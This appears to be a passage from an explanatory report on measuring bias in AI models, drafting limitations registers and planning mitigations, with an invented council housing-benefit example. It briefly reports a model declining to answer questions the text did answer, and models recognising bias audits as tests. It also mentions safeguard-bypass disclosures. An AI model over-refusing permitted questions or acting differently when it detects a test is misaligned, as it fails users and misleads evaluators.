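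Neither a better algorithm nor a human judge can avoid this conflict without predicting almost perfectly. An organisation has to choose a measure, and the choice should depend on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to a longer sentence, false positives do the most obvious harm, and Chouldechova shows that unequal false-positive rates then produce unequal punishment of people who would not have reoffended. If a flag leads to extra medical care, the patients the model misses may matter more. The theorem also takes the labels as given. If part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, a tool calibrated to arrests will misestimate the risk of crime.

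### Tests of language models

These measures need a known right answer for each person. Language models often do tasks that have no such answer, such as writing a reference or suggesting a salary, so researchers have developed other tests.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when it lacks information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives an example in which a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model is asked which of them was forgetful. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer.

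Sonnet 5 got 98.6% of the ambiguous questions right, but only 72.4% of the questions that included the necessary information. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, got 97.5% and 88.1%. Almost all of the drop in the second score came from Sonnet 5 answering "cannot be determined" when the text did determine the answer. A model can therefore avoid stereotypes the same way it can avoid hallucinations, by declining to answer too often.

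Anthropic also reports a bias score, where 0 means that a model's errors don't lean towards or away from stereotypes. Sonnet 5 scored 0.52% on the ambiguous questions. Under the benchmark's original formula, the score shrinks as accuracy rises, so a low score may only mean that the model made few errors. If Anthropic used that formula, more than two-thirds of Sonnet 5's few errors followed the stereotype.

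#### Changing only the name

Hiring is the most common subject of tests that resemble real decisions. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models with a method economists use to test human employers. They created pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White, and asked each model whether to call the applicant for about 6,000 real job openings.

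GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points, about the same as in the experiment with human employers. The 13 models released since then either showed no clear gap or slightly favoured Black names, by at most 3.0 points, for a small Llama model. Most of them also favoured women, and the largest gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

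Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the bias in post-training and later came closer to neutral. The pattern fits this explanation, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The ratings leaned towards applicants with Black names by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

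The design of the test mattered at least as much as the names. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of any name, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. When four applications were identical except for the names, every model ranked them equal. But when asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. An employer can therefore learn little from equal ranks on otherwise identical applications about how a model treats real candidates, who differ in many ways. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the ranking effects with disguised tests, in which the candidates also differed in quality.

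A name is also only a weak signal of who an applicant is. Keita and colleagues gave five older models 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each, varying the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words but keeping the work history, education and skills the same. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic", so the wording could explain part of the gap.

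To separate the effect of names, titles and pronouns from that of the descriptions, Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. Three of the four models in this part of the study still estimated a higher salary for the version with a male name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Where there was a detectable effect, these cues accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap. The descriptions, which would remain if an employer hid the names, accounted for the rest.

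Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues found gender differences in different directions, but they measured different things. A model could call back slightly more women and still suggest lower pay for them. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of a bias could also change with the cue that signalled the group.

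#### Implicit bias

A model can pass an explicit test such as BBQ and still associate groups with stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect a group with an idea. Each model received a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each.

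The score adds the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype to the share of Ben's that do, and subtracts 1. A balanced response scores 0 and a fully stereotyped one scores 1. When GPT-4 had to choose between "black" and "white", it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black" in one response. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

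They also tested decisions by having GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. Across all the tasks, bias was weaker in decisions than in the word lists. These prompts show which way a model leans when it must choose between two people with almost nothing else to distinguish them. A screener reading full résumés has more information, which may be why name audits find much smaller gaps.

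Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models and found that letting a model reason before answering sometimes greatly lowered its average score. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's and Llama 3.3's barely changed. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and o3, a separate model with built-in reasoning, scored 0.13. Reasoning did not reduce associations with neutral words such as "cause", so it does not simply weaken every association a model has learned from text.

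Bias results, like hallucination rates, therefore depend on the model's settings. Anthropic ran BBQ on Sonnet 5 with reasoning off, although reasoning is on by default for customers. Gao and colleagues also turned it off where they could. Deployers who use a model with reasoning on may see less bias or more abstention than in the published results, and would have to test to find out.

### What counts as politically neutral?

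Measuring political bias is harder because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic acknowledged there was no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

Anthropic's test measures neutrality as equal help for both sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make opposing requests on the same topic, and a Claude model grades whether the two answers are comparable in depth and quality. Sonnet 5 did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and refused 4.7% of the requests. Graders can disagree even under a single definition. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

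Stray and colleagues define neutrality by people's reactions. Suppose that 80% of one side and 50% of the other approve of one answer, 65% of each side approve of a second, and 40% of each side approve of a third. The second and third are equally balanced, but more people on each side approve of the second, so it is the neutral one. In general, they rule out any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other, then choose the most balanced of the remaining answers.

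The study tested this on 20 divisive US issues, using 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts. The default answers of the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, while Grok's did not lean that way overall. An answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs was most often the neutral one. Liberals' and conservatives' approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. This is encouraging, but the participants were all American, and the study left out purely factual disputes, where the answer that both sides like best may not be the true one.

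*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) takes its definition from Wikipedia, whose rules require articles to present significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe ones. An answer that gives each side one paragraph could satisfy Stray and colleagues but break these rules if one view has few supporters.

Researchers can also compare a model with political parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues, which researchers compared with the parties' positions. Five models usually ended up near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, so a model near the Swedish middle could still seem liberal to the participants in Stray and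 colleagues' survey.

Some apparent political bias may be hallucination. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well models relay the positions of German parties. With good source material, scores for the parties ranged from 94% to 99%. When the material did not contain the answer, a Qwen model's score for Die Linke, a left-wing party, was 28 points below its scores for the others. The gaps between parties came mainly from unsupported statements and misplaced confidence, with little contribution from slanted wording. A deployer who saw only the gap might try to correct the model's politics when it would be better to supply the party's programme.

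### Reducing bias, and what it costs

Developers can do most about bias before training, if they know how it got in. If the data leaves out some groups, adding examples from them helps, as the improvement after *Gender Shades* suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues' 84% reduction in bias shows that changing what the model predicts helps when the original target was a poor proxy. Neither remedy works for the other problem. For example, a larger sample of Black patients would only have made the hospital software better at predicting costs. Changing the target also requires data on what the hospital wants to know, which may be expensive to collect.

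During training, the developer of a predictive model can add a penalty for differences between groups. The penalty has to use a particular measure of those differences, and results from Chouldechova and from Kleinberg and colleagues mean that improving one measure may worsen another. Developers of language models rely more on post-training. If Gao and colleagues are right, post-training removed a 2-point gap in favour of White names and for a time created gaps of up to 3 points in the other direction. Post-training may also act mainly on bias that is openly expressed in a model's output. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that methods for reducing explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged, and Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, found that research on reducing implicit bias was still limited.

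After training, a deployer can set a different threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calculated how much of its maximum profit a lender using US credit scores would keep under different fairness measures. Approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group would preserve about 93%. Equalising both kinds of error would preserve 80%, and approving the same share of all applicants in every group would preserve 70%. Separate thresholds may also be illegal. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

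Researchers have tried to reduce bias in language models by editing the models' internal activity. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) shows that instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simple tests, failed when the prompts included details such as a company's name, its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Keita and colleagues note that the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. The study then identified and neutralised the patterns of activity that represent race and gender in open models. This cut the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them, with little loss of performance. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot use it.

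That employer still has cheaper options. It can turn on reasoning, though Apsel and Jones's results suggest that this helps with some models and does nothing for others, and it adds time and computing costs. It can shuffle the order of candidates and average the rankings, which removes the advantage of being listed first but multiplies the number of requests. It can also remove names from the résumés first, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine open models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' identities after researchers removed identifying details.

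Removing group information also makes bias harder to measure. A company that does not know which applicants are Black cannot calculate its error rate for them. In the EU, data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendment extended this legal basis to AI models and systems more widely. Organisations may use sensitive data this way only when strictly necessary, and must first consider synthetic or non-sensitive data. They must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete it in good time. The amendment does not require anyone to test for bias, so organisations can still choose not to, unless another duty applies.

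### What a bias statement should name

Developers often write little about fairness. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared AI ethics guidelines with published model cards and found that the cards focused on capability and reliability.

A usable bias statement lists which groups the developer tested and which it did not, the measure used, and the sample size. Readers need the list of untested groups because they may otherwise assume that the model works well for any group the statement leaves out. They need the measure because the developer of the hospital model above could truthfully report equal error rates, even though fewer than half of the model's flags in group B were correct.

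Sample size matters most when the result looks good. Suppose a clinic tests a transcription tool on 50 recordings of people with aphasia and finds no invented text. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of getting 50 clean recordings would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the clinic can rule out rates above about 6%, but not a rate of 4% or 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases. To rule out rates above 1%, the clinic would need about 300 clean recordings.

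Comparing groups takes even more data. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two applicants differently in only 5.8% of the pairs that Gao and colleagues tested. At that rate, a sample of 50 pairs would include about three with a difference. If two of those favoured the White name and one favoured the Black name, nobody could distinguish that split from chance.

A bias statement for GPT-5.4-mini based on these results might read: "With reasoning off, the model called back applicants with Black and White names at nearly the same rate (a difference of 0.14 percentage points, consistent with zero) in 24,024 matched pairs of applications for entry-level US jobs. The difference between men and women was 0.11 percentage points in 48,048 pairs, also consistent with zero. The test did not cover Hispanic or Asian names, disability, salary suggestions or the ranking of several candidates." An employer that wants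 the model to rank candidates would know from the last sentence to run its own test first.

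## What should an honest limitations register contain?

A deployer can use its limitations register to collect statements like the one for GPT-5.4-mini, which describes one weakness of one model, along with weaknesses it has found itself. No single standard prescribes what the register should contain, so each organisation has to work this out from documents with related purposes.

NIST, the US standards institute, is drafting a standard for AI documentation. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates for datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work because documentation practices at that level are less mature. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026, and the next revision may be the final one.

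Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use, but these are not registers of limitations. Canada's first federal register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all the entries. Some openly described a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others stressed accuracy and reliability, even for error-prone tasks such as checking identity documents, and some mentioned no risks, limitations or errors. The register columns listed in the paper include capabilities, data sources and results, but not limitations.

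### Documents that come close

The Model Facts label gives doctors and nurses a one-page summary of a predictive model. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. They designed the label at Duke University after a discussion about a model that predicted, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team had built the model to prompt early conversations about palliative care, but somebody asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

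The fact sheet for one model that predicts hospital deaths rules out using it to decide who needs intensive care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* explains that the model predicts death at any point during a hospital stay, so its predictions already reflect the treatment patients receive there. An older pneumonia model had rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who kept such patients out of intensive care because of their low scores would be withholding the treatment that had made the scores low.

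The sample label, for a sepsis model, has equally specific warnings against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Sendak and colleagues also wanted each label to report performance in the local population, and each new setting to have its own label. Duke has since added fields to match the 31 source attributes, as described in the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

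Other templates suggest what else a register could include. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose lists known failures separately from whatever the developer has not tested, and records the size and date of each test, the next review and a contact. *TechOps* (2025) offers a template for documenting a whole application, with guidance on interpreting its outputs. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) suggests recording the conditions in which a model is expected to perform poorly, rare events that developers have only simulated, and gaps in the range of conditions covered.

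One of the closest real examples comes from a small project, SDTM AI Knowledge Base. Its *Known Limitations* list covers an assistant that answers questions about clinical-trial data standards and runs on four AI platforms. The entries name the affected platforms and often give evidence and a workaround. The project asks users who find a new problem to send in the question, the answer and the version. The list has no severity ratings, owners or review dates, so readers cannot tell which problems matter most or who is working on them.

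### The fields, and what goes wrong without them

An entry should start with the conditions that trigger the limitation. Without these, operators have no reason to doubt one output more than another, and in practice they will probably trust every output. A doctor who knows that a transcription tool invents text during silences can focus on checking the parts of the transcript where nobody spoke.

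The register should next give the measured size of each limitation, with the denominator and the sample, so that readers can tell a rare nuisance from a routine failure. SDTM AI Knowledge Base reports that new instructions raised one platform's result on resisting hallucination from 65% to 94%, but its entry does not give the number of questions. If there were 17 questions, correct answers would have risen from 11 to 16.

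The evidence field records who ran the test, when, on what material and how they graded it, so that later readers can find mistakes in the test itself. *The Checking Problem* (2026) describes one in a study of four models on six business tasks. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same error as the key. Every automated check passed despite the error. The study also used cleaner documents than a real business would have, so it probably underestimates the models' shortcomings. The evidence field should mention such differences between the test and real use.

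The entry then identifies the people affected, including those who never use the system, and estimates how many there are. Without this field, a reader may see only an average, which can hide a group such as the speakers with aphasia.

Severity describes the worst plausible consequence and whether anyone could reverse it. If a register leaves it out, managers will tend to rank problems by frequency, putting a common spelling mistake above a rare wrong dose. Developers cannot judge severity alone, so the people who do the work the system supports need to help write the entry. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The experts said that developers often filled in the limitations section too vaguely, and that people without a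 clinical background struggle to judge which problems are critical.

Few templates ask how an operator would notice the failure. SDTM AI Knowledge Base explains this well for six long lists of codes, one of which has 2,536 terms. The assistant holds only a link to each list, so if it writes out the terms, the user knows that it has invented them. Some failures leave no visible sign, and the entry has to say so. Otherwise, managers may rely on operators to catch errors that operators cannot see.

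The mitigation field lists measures already in place and marks planned ones as planned. The register also needs a residual-risk field, because listing only the mitigation makes every problem look solved. Where possible, this field should use the same measure as the original problem.

Each entry also needs an owner, because documentation does not reduce risk directly (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The owner should be a named person with the authority to change how staff use the system or to stop its use. Amironesei and Dunietz advise against giving all documentation work to one person. Several people can therefore contribute to an entry, while the owner is responsible for getting the problem dealt with.

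A system's version covers the model, its settings, its instructions and any documents it searches. For one of its platforms, SDTM AI Knowledge Base tells colleagues to copy a particular version of the instructions word for word, because the protection against hallucination depends on it. A colleague who shortened the instructions would be running a different system, so the recorded result would no longer apply.

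The last field is the review date. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital of the EU AI Act under which providers' technical documentation for high-risk systems should stay up to date throughout the system's lifetime. A deployer's register also needs to stay up to date. An old entry may warn about a fault that the provider has fixed, so that operators learn to ignore warnings, or it may understate a fault that an update has made worse. A new release or an incident should prompt an earlier review.

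### What nobody tested, and what the provider will not disclose

A register, like a bias statement, needs a separate list of what nobody has tested. Chae and colleagues' safety card template has tick-boxes for common gaps, such as safety in other languages and use of the model with software tools. A deployer can be more specific by naming the untested group or task, explaining why it matters locally, and saying how to use the system until somebody runs a test.

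The clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted to know which patients had been left out of the training data, by design or by oversight. One mentioned pregnant women and people with a body mass index over 30 as examples. Without this information, the clinicians felt they could not judge whether a model applied to the patient in front of them.

Another list covers what the provider knows but will not disclose, such as the training data, error rates by language, or changes between versions. It should be separate because a deployer can test the system on an untested group itself, but to get undisclosed information it has to negotiate, require disclosure in the contract, or choose another supplier. Each line should give the question, the date and the provider's answer, because a blank could mean that the provider refused, that it does not know, or that nobody has asked.

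The American rule on hospital software set a precedent for recording missing information. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023), when a predictive tool came from another company, the health-record software had to show clearly which of the required facts were unavailable.

### Four tests of honesty

A register can have every field filled in and still mislead. Four questions help to expose this.

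Each entry should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. "The assistant may produce inaccurate information" is compatible with any test result, from one error in a million answers to an error in every answer. If the entry instead gives an error rate for a particular type of question, testing another sample could show that the rate is wrong.

Each entry should be able to change a decision made by an operator, manager or buyer. The intensive care warning on Duke's fact sheet, for example, advises doctors against something a colleague had seriously suggested. An entry that would not change what any reader does only makes the other entries harder to find.

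The register should distinguish the limitations of this deployment from those of the model in general. A provider's benchmark result is a reasonable starting point if the register labels it as such, but the deployer's error rate may be much higher or lower because its users, documents and instructions are different.

A register can mislead if someone chose its entries after seeing the results. If a team runs 20 tests and records only the three with the mildest problems, every entry is true, but the register is misleading. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to report selectively. Hindsight can also affect results unintentionally. *The Checking Problem* first calculated how much human review the models needed using a threshold chosen with hindsight, which internal checks later caught. A team can guard against this by writing down the questions, grading method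 and threshold before the test, then recording every result, including those that show no problem. Adding an entry after an incident is still honest, as long as its date shows when the team learned of the problem.

For an assistant that helps a council's advisers answer questions about housing benefit, "may produce inaccurate information" could become this (with invented figures):

> The assistant misstated the rule in 18 of 150 drafts (12%) about savings that do not count towards the savings limit, such as compensation for an injury. Most of the incorrect drafts told people who qualify that they do not. They cited the savings limit but not the list of exceptions. Two benefits specialists graded the drafts, which answered past enquiries, in October 2026 using a marking scheme fixed in advance.

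This register entry describes the council's own assistant and enquiries, and the council settled the marking scheme before it saw any results. A test on another 150 enquiries could prove the entry wrong. An adviser who reads the entry will look for the list of exceptions before sending a reply.

### A housing-benefit assistant

The rest of this example is also invented, including the council, the benefit rules and every figure. The assistant searches a collection of rules and drafts a reply, which an adviser checks and sends. The council handles about 800 enquiries a month.

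The problems in the example are realistic. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers who reviewed chatbots' legal advice found misstatements of law and procedure and incomplete accounts of people's options. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven models on 240 cases in which a person needed a referral to social services. The best model recommended exactly the right services in 67.5% of cases. No model included all of the person's requirements in its search in more than 39% of cases, and a missing requirement can affect whether the person is eligible.

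The council's register has these four entries:

| Field | False statement of a rule | Worse answers in Somali | Out-of-date law | Care leavers not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Savings that do not count towards the limit | Enquiries and replies in Somali | A rule that has changed since the last monthly update of the collection | Applicants under 25 who grew up in care and have special rules |
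| Size | Rule wrong in 18 of 150 drafts (12%), against 5 of 250 (2%) on other topics | 84 of 120 replies fully correct (70%), against 108 of 120 (90%) for the same questions in English | Old rent ceiling in 22 of 30 drafts (73%) during the two weeks after it changed | Unknown |
| Evidence | Two specialists graded past enquiries, October 2026 | Two Somali-speaking advisers graded translated questions, October 2026 | Check of every draft on the rent ceiling, 1–14 September 2026 | Only 3 of the 400 past enquiries came from care leavers |
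| People affected | About 40 enquiries a month | About 60 enquiries a month | Anyone who asks about the changed rule | About 15 enquiries a month |
| Severity | High: people who qualify may not apply, and may fall behind with rent | High: replies often omit deadlines | Medium: wrong amount, usually corrected when the person applies | High until tested |
| Sign for the adviser | Draft cites the limit but not the exceptions | None, unless the adviser reads Somali | Source date under the draft is earlier than the latest change | None in the draft; the adviser must ask about time in care |
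| Mitigation | Software shows the exceptions beside every draft about savings | An interpreter translates the enquiry and the checked English reply | Policy officer updates the collection on the day a rule changes | A specialist replies without the assistant |
| Residual risk | Advisers missed 5 of the 18 errors in a trial, which implies about 1 wrong reply a month | Errors the adviser misses in English; translation errors, not measured; two days' delay | Court rulings that change how a rule applies, not measured | Care leavers whom the adviser does not identify |
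| Owner | Head of benefits advice | Language services manager | Policy officer | Head of benefits advice |
| Version | Release 2.3 | Release 2.3 | Release 2.2; not yet retested on 2.3 | Release 2.3 |
| Review | 1 April 2027 or next release | 1 April 2027 or next release | 15 January 2027 | 1 March 2027, after a test with 100 enquiries |

A real register would give the owners' names as well as their jobs. The last entry belongs in the separate list of what nobody has tested, which has the same fields. The list of undisclosed information has one line: "On 5 November 2026 we asked the provider for the model's error rates by language. It declined, citing commercial confidentiality."

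The 12% in the first entry is the error rate for enquiries about exempt savings only. The council deliberately tested many of these, although they make up only 5% of all enquiries (40 of 800), so combining the two samples would overstate the assistant's overall error rate at 5.8% (23 errors in 400 drafts). Weighting each sample's error rate by how often that type of enquiry arrives gives 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%. The 12% is also uncertain, because with 18 errors in 150 drafts, the true rate for exempt savings could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 18%.

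In the Somali entry, the sign field determines the mitigation. An adviser who cannot read the reply cannot check it, so "the adviser checks every draft" would offer no protection. Using an interpreter lowers the assistant's error rate to the English rate, before the adviser's check, but makes Somali speakers wait two days longer. The register records this delay because it also disadvantages Somali speakers.

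The 73% in the entry on out-of-date law, which looks like the worst figure in the table, comes from one rule over two weeks and should not be applied to the rest of the year. The old ceiling came from a real document in the collection, so checking that each citation exists would not have caught the error.

The register should list the assistant's error rate for care leavers as "unknown" rather than "no errors found". The assistant answered all three past enquiries for this group correctly, but three cases are too few to rule out even a 60% error rate.

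### Objections to candour

Readers can miss the important entries in a long register. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that detailed documents can overwhelm readers and are harder to keep up to date. Chae and colleagues cite research which found that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They respond that model documentation is for technically capable developers rather than consumers, though they still advise against asking for too much. That response does not help a council adviser with a queue of enquiries, who is in much the same position as a consumer reading a privacy notice.

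It is better to give different readers different amounts of detail. The people Mingels and colleagues interviewed wanted a summary first and details on request. Of three formats, they liked the first page of the Model Facts label best, but they wanted facts it left out, such as the number of patients in the training data. The council could therefore keep the full register for owners and auditors and give its advisers a four-line summary: check the exceptions on savings, use an interpreter for Somali, compare the source date with the latest change, and send care leavers to a specialist. It can also sort the full register by severity and remove entries that would not change anyone's decision.

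Lawyers may object, with good reason, that a register creates evidence against its author. If an applicant lost months of benefit because of a misstated rule, the register would show that the council had known about the problem since October. But keeping no record offers less protection than it seems to, because the test results and emails would exist anyway, and courts commonly ask what an organisation should have known as well as what it did know. The most damaging entry would be a severe limitation with no mitigation and a review date that passed a year ago, and the council can avoid that by acting on its entries. Amironesei and Dunietz add that documentation can help an organisation meet its legal duties, but inaccurate documentation can expose it to legal risk.

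Careful wording can reduce legal exposure without hiding anything. An entry can report the finding, "70% of replies correct in Somali, 90% in English", without claiming that "the assistant discriminates against Somali speakers", which is a legal conclusion that the advisers who graded the replies are not qualified to draw. Managers may still stop testing so that they have nothing to record. The list of untested areas makes this less attractive, because it puts the decision not to test on record too.

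Candour can also help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz note that the same evaluation results can be useful to both honest and malicious users. Most limitations, such as the assistant confusing the rules on savings, are of no use to an attacker. But if a certain phrase made the assistant reveal other applicants' details, publishing that phrase would put those applicants at risk.

The balance between disclosure and secrecy depends on the system. In their safety card template for open-weight models, Chae and colleagues ask developers to name the most effective way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Attackers can experiment on these models as much as they like, so keeping the method secret helps relatively little. They have fewer chances to experiment on the council's assistant, so the council has more reason to keep the phrase secret.

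The register can still include the weakness. The main entry would describe the type of failure, the people at risk and the mitigation, while a restricted annex would hold the phrase itself until the provider had fixed the problem. Anyone who wants to move something into the annex should have to explain how publishing it would help somebody cause harm. The error rate for Somali speakers would not meet that condition, even if it embarrassed the provider.

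## How does a recorded limitation become a mitigation plan?

Suppose eleven neighbouring councils want to share the housing-benefit assistant, raising its output to about 10,000 replies a month. At present an adviser checks every draft. To save time, the twelve councils would have reviewers check a quarter of the replies before they are sent, and send the rest automatically. (These figures are again invented.) The register would still describe the assistant's limitations correctly, but several of its mitigations would fail. For replies sent automatically, no adviser would see the exceptions shown beside a draft about savings, or ask applicants whether they grew up in care.

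The councils could plan with a procedure from medical devices. The international standard ISO 14971, first published in 2000, sets out how manufacturers should manage risk. According to van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, it covers a device's whole life, from design to disposal. Adapted to a limitations register, the steps are:

1. List the ways the limitation could harm someone in this particular use.
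2. Rate how severe each harm would be and how likely it is.
3. Choose measures that prevent the harm or make it less severe.
4. Estimate the risk that remains.
5. Accept that risk or refuse it.
6. Decide which results, once the system is in use, would reopen the question.
7. Repeat the process when the model or its use changes.

### Hazards, severity and likelihood

The assistant sometimes misstates which savings count towards the limit. If it tells an eligible person that they do not qualify, they may never apply and may fall behind with the rent. Someone wrongly told that they qualify wastes an afternoon on a form. Van Vroonhoven advises assessing such cases as separate risks, because one fault can lead to harms that differ in kind and severity. Planners also have to include the milder harms, since a small harm that happens every day can be a larger risk than a severe one that almost never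 happens.

ISO 14971 lets manufacturers split the probability of harm into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then causes harm. If 16 of the 10,000 replies wrongly tell an eligible person that they do not qualify, P1 is 0.16%. If a quarter of those people give up, P2 is 25%. P is then 0.04%, or four people a month. The councils can estimate P1 by testing the assistant. P2 depends on what residents do next, so to estimate it the councils would have to contact a sample of people who had received wrong replies.

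Before they see any results, they should also decide how much risk they will accept. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a project could easily call whatever risk remains acceptable. Under ISO 14971, top management sets the policy, and the plan for each device states the criteria. In this example, the councils agree that wrong replies may cause at most one eligible person a month to lose their benefit. Many organisations make such decisions with a coloured chart that plots severity against probability. Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart isn't enough, because the criteria must also account for regulations and technical standards.

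### Why a warning is the weakest mitigation

ISO 14971 ranks the possible measures, and *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, gives the order with examples. The manufacturer first tries to make the design inherently safe, for instance by placing live electrical parts where nobody can touch them. If that is impossible, it adds a protective measure, such as a cover or an alarm. If the risk is still too high, it gives users information, such as a warning about high voltage or training in how to use the device.

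The EU AI Act puts the measures for high-risk systems in the same order. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control those it cannot eliminate, and also provide information and, where appropriate, training.

ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers, and a deployer can't redesign a commercial language model. But it does design the service around the model, so it can follow the same order:

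| Type of measure | Note-taking tool in a clinic | Housing-benefit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Pass only the stretches that contain speech to the model | Never send a refusal automatically; an adviser writes it |
| Protective measure | Highlight any sentence with no speech at that point in the recording | Hold back replies that the cited rule does not support |
| Information | Tell doctors to check the notes wherever the patient paused | Tell residents to confirm the reply with an adviser |

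The measures in the first row work even if everybody is tired or in a hurry, whereas a warning works only if the right person reads it, remembers it and acts on it every time. A warning takes little time or money to write, which may be why organisations are tempted to start with it.

Many published limitations don't even count as warnings in this sense. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes between disclosing a residual risk, which describes a danger, and giving information for safety, which tells the user what to do about it. Only the second is a risk control measure. For example, "Transcripts may include text nobody spoke" is a disclosure, while "Compare the note with the recording wherever the patient paused" is an instruction that could prevent some harm. A disclosure is still useful to a buyer choosing between products, but it doesn't count as a mitigation in a plan.

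Human review is harder to classify. A policy that doctors must check every note is close to a warning. Software that files a note only after the doctor approves it is a protective measure, though a doctor can approve a note without reading it. Either way, the councils need to measure how many errors their reviewers catch before relying on human review.

Each new measure also needs checking. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that the measure is in place, that it works, and that it has not introduced new risks. For example, if the councils' source check also holds back 5% of the correct replies, advisers will have another 480 replies a month to deal with, and the affected residents will wait longer.

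### How many wrong answers remain?

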